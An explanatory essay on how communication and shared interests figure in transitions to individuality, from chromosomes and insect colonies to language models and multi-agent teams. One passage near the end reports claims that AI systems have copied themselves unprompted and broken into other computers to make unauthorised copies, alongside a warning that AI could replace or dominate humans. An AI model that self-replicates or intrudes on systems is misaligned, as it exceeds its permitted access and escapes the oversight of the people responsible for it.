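# Communication and the Merging of Many Agents into One, in Biology and in AI

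## What it takes for many agents to become one

The cells of an animal's body descend from single-celled organisms that lived and reproduced on their own. A liver or muscle cell cannot do that. It dies with the body, and its genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm. Biologists call it a transition in individuality when units that once lived and reproduced alone evolve to do so only as parts of a larger unit. Such transitions have happened several times in the history of life, often alongside new ways of passing information between the parts. Researchers disagree about whether communication brings the parts together, develops because they are already together, or merely helps the process along. The same question arises for AI, because AI systems can pass each other things that no two animals can, including parts of their internal state.

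An animal's cells also act together. After a meal, cells in the pancreas release insulin, and muscle and fat cells respond by taking sugar out of the blood. We can explain why a fox is crossing a field by saying that it is hungry and has smelled a rabbit, without describing what each of its cells is doing. A group like this is a higher-level agent, meaning that the group itself pursues goals coherently, so its aims and information best explain its behaviour.

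A crowd of pedestrians in a town centre is not an agent, even though its members are far more capable than cells and see and hear one another all the time. Christian List's essay *Collective Wisdom* attributes this to a lack of integration, because a crowd has no voting procedure, no rules of deliberation and no other way to form a judgment of its own. Agents can evidently exchange a great deal of information without becoming one agent.

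Information also passes through a crowd mostly by cues rather than signals. A pedestrian who slows down because the person ahead has slowed is using a cue, a feature that a receiver can use as information although it did not arise for that purpose. Insulin is a signal because it evolved to change the behaviour of the cells that receive it, and it works because their response evolved too. Signals can also be designed, as traffic lights are. Both cues and signals carry information, which engineers measure in bits. The result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. A coin that always lands heads provides zero bits because the result was never in doubt.

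### Different information and different interests

Members of a group may fail to act as one because they know different things or because they want different things. For cells and insects, "want" is shorthand for whichever outcome leaves more copies of their genes. The two obstacles often occur together but need different remedies.

Economists have studied the case in which agents differ only in what they know. Jacob Marschak began this work, known as team theory, in the 1950s, and he and Roy Radner set it out in a book in 1972. Radner (2018) defines a team as a set of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. Each member observes some of the relevant facts and acts on them. The problem is to choose in advance a rule for each member so that the rules together give the best result on average.

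Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, works through an example. Several managers each hold a stock of one resource, and each manager knows only the size of their own stock. Making one unit of a joint product takes one unit of every resource, so the smallest contribution limits output and anything contributed beyond it goes to waste. A manager can also hold resources back for another use, which is worth less than the joint product. If manager *i* has x*ᵢ* units, contributes c*ᵢ* of them, and can get a value of w*ᵢ* for each unit held back, the team's payoff is

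min(c₁, …, cₙ) + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ).

If every manager knew how much of each resource was available, each would contribute an amount equal to the stock of the scarcest one. Arrow shows that without this knowledge, the best available rule is for every manager to contribute their whole stock up to a common ceiling and hold back the rest.

Suppose a team has two managers, each stock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, and a unit held back is worth a quarter of a unit of the joint product. Arrow's formula then puts the ceiling at 50, and the team earns 35.4 on average if neither manager knows the size of the other's stock. If they can tell each other before they act, the average rises to 41.7, so the team should give up no more than about 6 units to communicate. Arrow notes that more informative messages raise the expected payoff but will presumably take more resources to send.

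All of this depends on the shared payoff. The economist Theodore Groves observed that standard team problems involve no incentive problem because they contain no conflict of interest. If each manager in the example instead kept the value of whatever they held back and got nothing from the joint product, each would do best to contribute nothing, whatever the other reported. They could still exchange the same messages as before, but their reports would be cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify.

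Animals and microbes face the same problem. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) note in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* that cheats can exploit a communication system by ignoring signals to cooperate or by sending dishonest ones. How serious this is depends on common interest, the degree to which two agents rank the possible outcomes in the same order. Communication may still help where interests differ, for instance by exposing cheats or allowing a bargain, but only if it changes what the members stand to gain. Passing facts from one member to another will not do that by itself.

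### Three yardsticks of unity

Evolutionary biologists, information theorists and philosophers use different tests for whether a group has become one thing, and a group can pass one test and fail another.

West and colleagues set two conditions for an evolutionary transition in individuality. The members must be able to replicate only as part of the larger unit, and there must be so little conflict within it that the whole can count as an organism, which natural selection shapes to maximise its own reproductive success. Animal bodies and honeybee colonies meet both conditions. A group can also meet one without the other. Social aphids have little conflict, but they do not depend on the group to reproduce. In colonies of *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, the members depend on one another, but considerable conflict remains. West and colleagues judge that human societies meet neither condition.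 AI systems do not breed, so this test needs some adapting for them. The nearest equivalent is probably to ask whether a component can still run, and whether people can still copy it, apart from the rest.

The informational measure of individuality does not require reproduction. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) treat an individual as something that carries information from its own past into its own future. Their basic quantity, autonomy, is the number of bits that a system's present state provides about its next state. They propose finding where an individual ends by starting with a few measured variables and adding more as long as each one improves the prediction. Adding an animal's metabolism to a description of its muscles makes its future behaviour easier to predict, but adding another animal's limbs probably does not. On this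 account, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals, as a body contains cells.

But their mathematics implies that autonomy can never fall when the system gets bigger. Two unconnected animals taken together therefore score higher than either does alone, though nobody would call them a single individual. A test for merging has to measure whether the past of the whole predicts its future better than the parts do separately.

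Two on-off switches can show the difference, if all four starting combinations are equally likely. When each switch stays as it is, its present state gives one bit about its own next state, and the pair gives two bits, the sum of the two. Now suppose the switches are connected so that, at every step, the first is on if exactly one of the two was on, and the second copies the first's previous state. Knowing one switch's state then gives zero bits about its own next state, but knowing both still gives two bits about the pair's next state, so all of the predictive information belongs to the pair.

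Exact copies cause a further difficulty, which will matter for software. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, points out that two perfect copies have identical contents, so no measure of their contents can tell them apart. Cause and effect can distinguish them, because disturbing one copy changes its own future but need not change the other's. Doubrovinski develops this idea for cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that update by fixed rules, but it applies to anything that can be duplicated.

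The connected switches score well on the informational yardstick although they have no aims. The agential yardstick is meant to measure whether a group has one consistent set of beliefs and aims that guides what it does. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, show that achieving this takes more than members telling each other everything they think.

Their example, which comes from earlier work by legal scholars, is a court with three judges. The law holds a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and not otherwise. The judges vote as follows:

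| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority is not. Judge 1 sees no breach and Judge 2 sees no contract, so both reject liability, while Judge 3 accepts both premises and the conclusion. The majority therefore accepts that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, but denies the liability that follows. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It arises because Judges 1 and 3 form the majority on the contract, Judges 2 and 3 form the majority on the breach, and only Judge 3 accepts both.

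The judges in the example can reach inconsistent group judgments even if they have all read the same documents, want the correct verdict, and can see how the others voted. The problem also extends beyond simple majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always turn consistent and complete individual judgments into consistent and complete group judgments if it also meets three conditions: it accepts any combination of individual views, gives every member equal weight, and treats every proposition in the same way. They acknowledge that the last condition is a strong one. Groups that stay consistent do so by giving up at least one of the three.

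A court can, for example, vote only on the premises and derive the verdict from the results. In the case above, it would then find the defendant liable even though two of its three judges would vote against liability. This method can even produce a decision that every member opposes. Suppose three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each opposes it because they reject one of the premises, but every premise has majority support, so a group that reasons from the premises would give up the pay rise. Groups can also hand the decision to one person, as companies often do with their directors. Or members can talk until their views converge, although List and Pettit treat it as an open question whether discussion reliably has that effect. Majority voting can also give consistent results without full agreement. With an odd number of members, it does so if they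 can stand in a line where, on every proposition, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority view then matches that of the person in the middle, whose views are consistent.

The problem gets worse over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When it votes on the rest of the budget in September, its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide, whatever its members think by then. To stay consistent, a group needs a record of its decisions and a procedure for respecting them. Communication helps to supply both, but a group whose members talk constantly may still have neither. A group can also meet this standard without meeting the evolutionary one, since even the judges of a perfectly consistent court have children of their own.

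### Some terms for language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be separated into components in ways that animals cannot. A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that takes in text and estimates which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the network responds to any input. In ordinary use, they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are temporary numbers that the network computes while processing a particular input. Its context is the text it has available at a given moment, such as the conversation so far or a document that a user has pasted in. To avoid processing all that text again for every new word, the model stores some of its activations, known as keys and values, in a KV cache.

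An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once. They begin as exact copies, much like the ones Doubrovinski describes, and diverge as their contexts fill with different text. What one instance has read then reaches the others only if it is passed on, usually as text.

Agents can lose information when they try to act as one by communicating through text. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a setup based directly on team theory, in which language models were the team members and the whole team received a single payoff. The researchers took decision problems from law, finance, medicine and software engineering, and identified the minimal set of facts needed to answer each one correctly. They either gave all the facts to a single model or divided them among several participants,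 whom a coordinator questioned one at a time before making the decision. Across eight models, dividing the facts lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when the participants had to find their facts in the original documents.

The comparison slightly favours the single model, because the researchers kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when given all the facts. Even so, the gap is large for teams whose task gave them no conflict of interest. The models were free to share what they knew, but much of the benefit expected from communication under team theory did not appear. Training can recover some of that loss. When Park and colleagues trained models only on the quality of the team's final decision, the decisions improved, and the models also changed how they took part, who spoke next and what they passed on.

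## The view that new ways of carrying information create new individuals

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry tried to explain why some lineages have become much more complex than their ancestors. They traced the increase to a short series of events, and in a paper the same year they wrote that these "involved changes in the way information is stored and transmitted". Maynard Smith later told Web of Stories that the transmission of information is what really matters in evolution, and almost in all of biology.

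They listed eight transitions. The right-hand column below summarises how each changed the handling of information, mostly as the evolutionary theorists Jablonka and Lamb (2006) describe it in *The evolution of information in the major transitions*.

| From | To | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate replicating molecules | Molecules enclosed in compartments, the first simple cells | Compartments passed on their molecules as a group |
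| Independent genes | Chromosomes | Cells copied and passed on linked genes together |
| RNA as both store and enzyme | DNA as store, proteins as enzymes | DNA took over storage, and a code linked it to proteins |
| Prokaryotes, such as bacteria | Eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus | Formerly separate cells began to reproduce in step |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Offspring combined genes from two parents |
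| Single cells | Organisms with many specialised cells | Cells passed on their type as well as their genes |
| Solitary animals | Colonies in which some members do not breed | Members learned from one another |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | People passed on information in symbols |

The word "involved" is cautious, since a transition can involve a change in information without resulting from it. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) extend the list to computers in *Information in the Biosphere*. In an article for The Conversation, they made the stronger claim that all the major transitions "have come about via changes to information storage and transmission".

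### Chromosomes and the genetic code

Chromosomes are the strongest evidence for the bolder claim. Loose genes inside an early cell would have competed, because whichever copied itself fastest left the most copies, whether or not the cell needed it. When the cell divided, one of its daughters could end up without an essential gene. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry argued that linking the genes into a chromosome solved both problems, because the cell then copies them all together and each daughter gets a complete set. *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information in Ecosystem Transformations* (Robin, Denton and colleagues, 2021) cites models in which linked genes spread under some conditions even if copying two takes twice as long as copying one.

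In this case, the new way of passing on information and the new unit are the same thing. When genes can reach the next generation only together, they all benefit from whatever helps the cell.

The switch from RNA to DNA and proteins worked differently. RNA is a chemical relative of DNA. In early life it probably both stored information and acted as an enzyme, a molecule that speeds up chemical reactions. But RNA copying is error-prone. Gillings and colleagues put the error rate at between one in 10,000 and one in a million letters for RNA, and between one in 100 million and one in 10 billion for DNA. At the worst RNA rate, each copy of a 10,000-letter sequence contains one new error on average, and each copy of a million-letter sequence contains 100, too many for natural selection to keep the longer sequence intact. At the worst DNA rate, only about one in 100 copies of the million-letter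 sequence contains a new error.

*Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) explains how proteins brought a further gain. RNA with more letters in its alphabet could have catalysed more kinds of reaction, but it would have been copied less accurately. Proteins avoid this trade-off because cells build them from instructions in the genes instead of copying them. Together, DNA and proteins greatly raised the limit on how complex a single cell could become, but they did not bring separate cells together.

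### Inheritance outside DNA

Jablonka and Lamb think that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry leave out too much by writing mainly about genes. Jablonka and Lamb count something as information when a receiver can react to its form, and to variations in that form, in a way that serves a function. Day length therefore carries information for a plant that flowers in spring, but not for a stone. The definition covers cues as well as signals.

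Inheritance is then a special case of communication, in which the receiver rebuilds the sender's state and a change in the sender leads to a similar change in the receiver. This happens when a cell passes DNA to its daughters, and also when a young bird learns a song from its elders, though the bird's genes don't change.

Jablonka and Lamb's main example is cell memory. A person's skin and liver cells have essentially the same DNA, but each normally produces more cells of its own type when it divides. This is partly because cells carry chemical marks on their DNA, and on the proteins that package it, which affect which genes are active. Cells can rebuild these marks after dividing. Biologists call this epigenetic inheritance. Jablonka and Lamb argue that without it, the cells of an early multicellular organism would have slipped into the wrong roles and harmed the whole organism.

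Cell memory may also limit competition between cells in the body. Almost every cell in an animal has a full set of genes, so in principle almost any cell could become an egg or a sperm. But a specialised cell carries marks from every step of its development, and it would have to erase them to produce healthy offspring. Jablonka and Lamb point to mammal cloning, which in 2006 rarely succeeded and often produced abnormal animals when it did. They suggest that this difficulty may explain why many animals set aside their future eggs and sperm early in the embryo, before those cells have many marks to erase.

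They also describe a model by Michael Lachmann and Guy Sella in which cell memory leads some cells to give up reproduction. The model starts with a simple organism that has two types of cell, A and B, with the same genes. Either type can act as a spore and grow into a whole new organism, because each can give rise to the other. Then a heritable change outside the DNA turns A into an improved version, A′, and organisms with A′ cells do better. An A′ spore can produce both A′ and B cells, but a B spore can still produce only the old A. Natural selection may eliminate A′, or it may favour a further change that lets B cells produce A′ as well. The third possibility is that B cells give their resources to A′ cells, which reproduce for both. The organism would then have separate reproductive and supporting cells that are genetically identical.

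The model illustrates well how a system of inheritance could reorganise a group, but it depends on genetic relatedness as well as information. B cells can give up reproduction because A′ cells carry the same genes.

The timing is also a problem for the bolder claim. Single-celled organisms also pass their state of activity on to their daughter cells, so cell memory is probably older than multicellular bodies. Its first appearance did not make those cells join together. Jablonka and Lamb accept this, and infer that early multicellular organisms took over an existing system and improved it. Their own claim is that inheritance systems and new kinds of individual evolved together, each changing the other.

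They make a similar argument about animal groups, based on Jablonka's work with Eytan Avital. Theories of social evolution usually explain cooperation by shared genes. Avital and Jablonka suggest that in some birds and mammals, shared learned behaviour is part of the explanation, and that groups break up when their members stop learning from one another. Traditions can then differ between groups and affect which groups grow. This may explain why such groups stay together, but it does not explain a transition in individuality, because their members can still reproduce individually.

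### Nervous systems and the 2015 revision

Jablonka and Lamb also wanted to add the nervous system to the list of transitions. They reasoned that if changes in how organisms store, transmit and process information mark a transition, the nervous system must belong on the list because it introduced a new type of information. They admit that they had overlooked it because they were concentrating on information that passes between individuals, while nerve impulses pass between cells within an individual.

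Animals already had hormones, but nerve cells can send messages faster and to more specific targets. A receiving cell can combine several inputs, and the same chemical can have different effects in different places. Even ten nerve cells, each of which may or may not send a connection to each of the others, allow 2⁹⁰ wiring patterns, or about 10²⁷. Nervous systems also let animals perceive what others were doing and learn from it, which made animal traditions and eventually language possible.

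Szathmáry did not adopt the proposal when he revised the list in 2015. His version has seven transitions, with chromosomes treated as part of the origin of cells and sex as part of the origin of eukaryotes. It also adds plastids, which descend from free-living bacteria and carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae. His table has one column for the transition in individuality and another for any new type of information storage, use and transmission. The first three rows below paraphrase his entries. His table has no row for nervous systems, so the last row below follows Jablonka and Lamb.

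| | Transition in individuality | New type of information storage, use and transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Multicellularity | Cells that stay together can specialise and divide labour | Epigenetic inheritance that can pass on many different states |
| Insect colonies and similar animal societies | Colonies become organisms or "superorganisms" | Animal signals and social learning |
| Language | Large groups of non-relatives cooperate and negotiate who does what | Symbols combined by complex grammar |
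| Nervous systems | None, though labour within the body becomes more divided | Nerve impulses and circuits |

Szathmáry suggests that the nervous system may instead be what he calls a filial transition. In the lecture slides *Major transitions 2.0 and human origins and evolution*, he describes this as a new evolving system inserted into an existing individual. The vertebrate immune system is another of his examples. Its cells multiply and vary within the body, and those that recognise an infection multiply most. For the brain, he proposes in the slides that patterns of connection or activity might copy themselves from one network of nerve cells to another, though this is much more speculative.

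The language entry is also weaker than the two above it, because Szathmáry does not think a human society is an individual in the way an animal or a beehive is. He counts language as a transition because groups with different cultures can compete and their customs and rules help hold them together.

### Fusions and information leaps

Jablonka and Lamb themselves identified the main difficulty with the list, which is that neither the switch to DNA and proteins nor the arrival of language combined lower-level entities into a new higher-level one. A cell with DNA is still a single cell, and a community that talks is still a social group. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), critics have attacked the original list mainly for lacking theoretical unity, and research has since shifted towards how individuals form larger ones.

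Sex is also an awkward case for this view. An asexual parent passes nearly all of its genes to each of its offspring. In sexual reproduction, each gene has only a 50% chance of reaching a given offspring, and organisms must combine their genes with a partner's to reproduce. Jablonka and Lamb describe this as genetic communication. A sexual population can exchange genes in every generation for millions of years, but it does not become an individual, because it does not function or reproduce as a unit.

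Robin and colleagues therefore divide the major transitions into two classes. "Fusions" are transitions in individuality, as when the bacterial ancestors of mitochondria, which supply energy to our cells, began living inside another cell. "Information Leaps" are new ways of storing or passing on information, such as DNA and epigenetic marks.

A leap may still make a later fusion possible. Robin and colleagues call a step a "facilitating transition" if it was necessary for a later change in the world's ecosystems but not enough to cause it. Their main example is the eukaryotic cell, which remained a minor part of bacterial ecosystems for about a billion years before large animals and plants evolved from it. They suggest that epigenetic inheritance may also have been one, because it helped dividing cells to specialise. Epigenetic inheritance appeared early, in single cells, which fits this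 suggestion better than it fits the claim that epigenetic inheritance created multicellular bodies.

Szathmáry replies that the list was always meant to cover two subjects, and calls this "a feature rather than a bug". Anything that evolves by natural selection must multiply and pass on its variations, so a theory of how evolution itself has changed should study both multiplication and inheritance. He adds that nobody claimed every transition would have every common feature. This is a reasonable defence of the list, but it does not show that the two kinds of change have the same cause.

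Szathmáry also makes the stronger claim that some new inheritance system is arguably present in every transition on his list. This depends on what counts as new. Jablonka and Lamb's table lists no additional type of hereditary information for the origin of eukaryotes or multicellular organisms. Szathmáry counts epigenetic inheritance as new in multicellular organisms because it can pass on many more states there. For plastids, he lists a genome made of compartments that work well together, which is closer to a description of the fusion itself than to a new inheritance system.

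*Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015) offers a more convincing link, pointing out that new units may form when reproduction synchronizes the transmission of information. Chromosomes synchronize the transmission of genes. A host that passes its microbes directly to its offspring synchronizes the transmission of two species, since the microbes then depend on the host's reproduction for their own. In these cases, a change in the flow of information does help to create an individual. But the information flows from parents to offspring, and the members may not exchange anything new with each other. The view is therefore much better supported as an account of inheritance than as an account of communication between members.

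Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also relied on more than information. They argued that larger units could evolve because their members gained more by cooperating than by competing, and that this probably required both relatedness and benefits that no member could achieve alone. Szathmáry now argues that early words and large-scale cooperation evolved together, and that neither would have worked without the other. This is plausible, but it makes communication only half of the explanation.

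### Digital information as a further transition

Gillings and colleagues argue that life is now going through another transition of this kind, from biological to digital information. Computers copy digital files with very few errors, and some files spread much faster than others. Software can act on these files or combine them into something new. They estimate that less than 1% of the information people stored with technology was digital in the mid-1980s, and more than 99% by 2016.

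Gillings and colleagues put the world's digital storage at about 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014. That was some 500 times the roughly 10¹⁹ bytes needed to store one copy of every living person's genome. The DNA in all the cells on Earth comes to about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes, and they calculate that digital storage could match it in about 110 years if it grows 38% a year. At 30%, the bottom of their range, it would take about 135 years.

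These numbers show how fast the new medium is growing, but they are of little use in judging whether anything is merging. The DNA total counts an animal's genome once for every cell, and unread disks in storage would add to the digital total without connecting anyone. Gillings and colleagues think that biological and digital information might compete, or might fuse into a "superorganism" that divides the work of handling information between people and machines.

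Szathmáry has since become more worried about competition. He, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels warned in 2026 that AI systems may soon be able to evolve by natural selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they had overstated how close this is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and have broken into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but say that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry called the possible result a new "major transition" in which AI would replace or at least dominate humans. But if AI replaced us, that would be a transition in what evolves on Earth, not a merger between people and machines.

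In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) sets out further conditions that a merger would have to meet. He notes that language and tools have greatly changed human evolution without producing new individuals, and he thinks today's AI systems are broadly similar. Developers retrain and update them, so they accumulate improvements, but they persist without having offspring. AI systems may affect which people have more children, and Rainey thinks this could move selection towards acting on people and AI as a unit. That would not be enough for a merger while only the people reproduce.

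Rainey considers two ways a combined human-AI individual could evolve. In the first, AI systems might form their own lineages, and humans and AI might become so dependent on each other that neither could reproduce successfully without the other. This would resemble the origin of mitochondria, and the partners would need some way to control conflicts between them. In the second, AI might become part of how humans develop and pass from one generation to the next along with our genes. A child might grow up with a modified copy of the system that helped raise its parents. In both cases, natural selection could act on the combination only if human-AI pairs produced new pairs that resembled them and some kinds of pair left more descendants than others.

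## The view that shared interests must come before communication

Rainey's conditions for a combined human-AI individual concern how the partners reproduce, not how well they communicate. Many biologists who study social behaviour explain the earlier transitions similarly. Andrew Bourke (*Principles of Social Evolution*, 2011) and West and colleagues argue that members unite when their reproductive interests coincide, meaning that each leaves the most copies of its genes by helping the whole group reproduce. In this view, elaborate communication then evolves because the members' interests already coincide.

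West and colleagues divide a transition into two steps. Separate individuals first form a cooperative group, and the group later becomes an integrated whole. They say this requires communication, along with cooperation, division of labour, mutual dependence and very little conflict. But signals last only if both sides benefit from them on average. If responding to a signal usually harms the receivers, natural selection favours receivers that ignore it, and senders then gain nothing by sending it. Even bacteria can exploit a signal, by using what their neighbours produce in response to it while producing nothing themselves.

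In line with this view, *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) defines an individual partly by the "common reproductive goals" of its parts and leaves out new ways of handling information. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* notes that sex and language no longer count as major transitions under this approach.

Members of a group can share interests because they are related, like the cells of a body, which descend from a single fertilised egg. They can also share interests because they can reproduce only together. The ancestors of mitochondria were not related to the cell that took them in, but once both depended on that cell's division to reproduce, neither had much to gain by harming the other.

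### Hamilton's rule and lifetime monogamy

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. Genes for helping can spread if

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings.

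Suppose a bird could either raise two chicks of its own or help its full brother raise five more than he would alone. Then rb is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than the two chicks the bird gives up, so selection favours helping. If he is only a half-brother, rb is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, and selection favours breeding.

A young female wasp faces a similar choice between founding her own nest and staying to help her mother. If her mother has mated with only one male, her siblings are as closely related to her, on average, as her own offspring would be. (Female ants, bees and wasps share more genes with full sisters than with brothers, but the average is still 1/2 if there are equal numbers of each.) Staying then passes on more of her genes if her help adds even slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up. If her mother has mated equally with two males, her average relatedness to her siblings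 falls to 3/8. A daughter who gives up three offspring must then add more than four siblings for staying to do the same.

The biologist Jacobus Boomsma concluded from this reasoning that lifetime monogamy was crucial to the evolution of worker castes. William Hughes and colleagues tested this in 2008 by reconstructing the mating habits of ancestral ants, bees and wasps from their family tree. They inferred that colonies with workers evolved eight times in this group, each time in a species whose females mated with a single male. Multiple mating, which is normal for honeybee queens today, came later.

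*The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* points out that most of the ancestral species in this group seem to have been monogamous anyway. We would therefore expect the ancestors of social species to be monogamous whether or not monogamy mattered, so finding it in eight out of eight cases is not conclusive. All ants, bees and wasps also share an unusual way of determining sex, in which males hatch from unfertilised eggs, so Hughes's method would find that trait behind all eight origins as well.

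*Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* (Boomsma, 2025) defends the hypothesis against a newer model in which mothers underfeed their daughters and altruism evolves even when siblings are less closely related. Boomsma replies that the model describes situations that have not occurred in nature, because in several relevant groups of bees and wasps, nobody has shown that multiple mating is more than a rare exception. This makes it less likely that workers evolved in families with several fathers. It also strengthens the objection to the eight origins, because it suggests that few ancestors mated multiply and could be compared with them.

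Models of the process also disagree. Nonacs (2011), in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, ran simulations in which helping often spread faster when females mated with several males. Their offspring were less closely related, but each brood was more likely to include at least one helper. Another mathematical analysis found no consistent effect of monogamy on whether workers evolve to be sterile. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, reworked that analysis to include genes that make workers only partly sterile, and found that monogamy favours the evolution of sterility. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025) found that workers could in principle evolve even when females mated with two or three males, if colonies grew fast enough.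 But at the growth rate the researchers measured in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, helping could spread only when females mated with one male.

Monogamy therefore probably made worker castes much easier to evolve, though it may not have been necessary. These studies support the claim that interests were closely aligned at the start. They do not test whether complex communication came afterwards, because none of them dates the origin of the pheromones that queens now use to signal to workers, or of any other signal.

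### How a difference in interests limits talk

Economists have a precise account of how conflicting interests limit communication. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has information that a receiver needs, and whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. The sender might be an adviser who knows the flood risk and always wants the government to spend a little more on flood defences than the government itself would want.

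In the standard version of the model, the sender observes a state t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message. The receiver cannot see t, but reads the message and chooses an action y. Their payoffs are

receiver: −(y − t)²

sender: −(y − t − b)²

The receiver does best when y equals t, and the sender does best when y equals t + b. Both know b, the sender's bias, and the messages are cheap talk.

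Complete honesty cannot last if b is above zero. A receiver who believed every report would choose whatever number the sender named, so the sender would report t + b instead of t. The receiver would realise this and stop taking the reports at face value. Communication can also always fail completely. If the receiver ignores every message and chooses 1/2, the sender has no reason to send anything meaningful, and if the messages mean nothing, the receiver is right to ignore them.

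Between these extremes, the sender can give a vague but honest answer. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare works through the case in which the sender reports only whether the state is below or above some cut, k. After "low", the receiver's best guess is the middle of the lower interval, k/2. After "high", it is the middle of the upper one, (1 + k)/2. A sender who observes a state exactly at the cut must have no preference between the two messages, which means that the sender's ideal action has to lie halfway between the two guesses:

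k + b = ½ [k/2 + (1 + k)/2], so k = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the receiver chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. At a state of 0.3, the sender wants the receiver to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both. At a state of 0.2, the sender wants 0.3, so it prefers truthfully saying "low" and getting 0.15 to exaggerating and getting 0.65. Exaggerating is unattractive because the word "high" is so vague that it moves the receiver's choice further than the sender wants.

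The same condition applies at every cut if there are more than two messages, and it makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, they must add up to 1:

Nℓ + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since ℓ must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives an equivalent limit for a model in which the receiver is the biased one. The table gives the results for three levels of bias and the average information the messages convey.

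| Bias b | 2N(N − 1)b | Messages possible | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.84 for N = 7, 1.12 for N = 8 | 7 | 2.55 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.4 for N = 2, 1.2 for N = 3 | 2 | 0.88 bits |
| 0.25 or more | 1 or more for N = 2 | None that inform | 0 bits |

Even with a bias of 0.01, the seven messages differ greatly in precision. The lowest covers an interval of about 0.02, and the highest about 0.26.

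Sobel and Crawford prove that under much more general assumptions the sender still reveals only which interval the state lies in. They also show that the most informative outcome becomes more valuable to the receiver as the sender's and receiver's preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in one of the proofs, but the theorem itself was right.

Once differing interests limit how much a message can convey, allowing longer messages therefore adds nothing. If the adviser with a bias of 0.1 could previously send only one word and can now send a thousand pages of claims that nobody can check, the government still learns only whether the state is above or below 0.3.

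People behave roughly as the model predicts when they play such games for money. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) describe two experiments, one by Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji and one by Cai and Wang, in which senders conveyed less information as the bias grew. But people also communicated more than the model predicts. In Cai and Wang's experiment, senders were more truthful and receivers more trusting than predicted, even when the bias was so large that the model predicts no communication. Their average payoffs were still close to the predicted ones.

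The design of a conversation can also matter, even though its capacity does not. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that a slightly unreliable channel can be better than a perfect one. They take a bias of 0.1 and suppose that a random message replaces the real one in 1 of every 126 cases. A receiver who gets a "very low" message knows it may be a mistake, so chooses a higher action than the message alone would justify. This suits the sender, who wanted a higher action anyway. Three messages become possible, with cuts at 0.04 and 0.32, and the receiver's average loss falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200. Krishna and Morgan found that several rounds of two-way conversation can have a similar benefit.

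But these gains are limited. Blume, Board and Kawamura show that, at a particular bias, the right amount of noise achieves the best result any communication device could give. The receiver can do better by committing in advance to let an arbitrator decide based on the sender's messages, but that means giving up control of the decision, which goes beyond changing how the two communicate.

### What can keep signals honest

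Many animals signal honestly to rivals or potential mates whose interests differ from their own. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that these signals are reliable because they burden the signaller, an idea he called the handicap principle. A peacock with an enormous tail shows that he can survive despite the burden, which a weaker male could not. Most biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which honest signals evolve if a stronger signal harms low-quality males more than high-quality ones.

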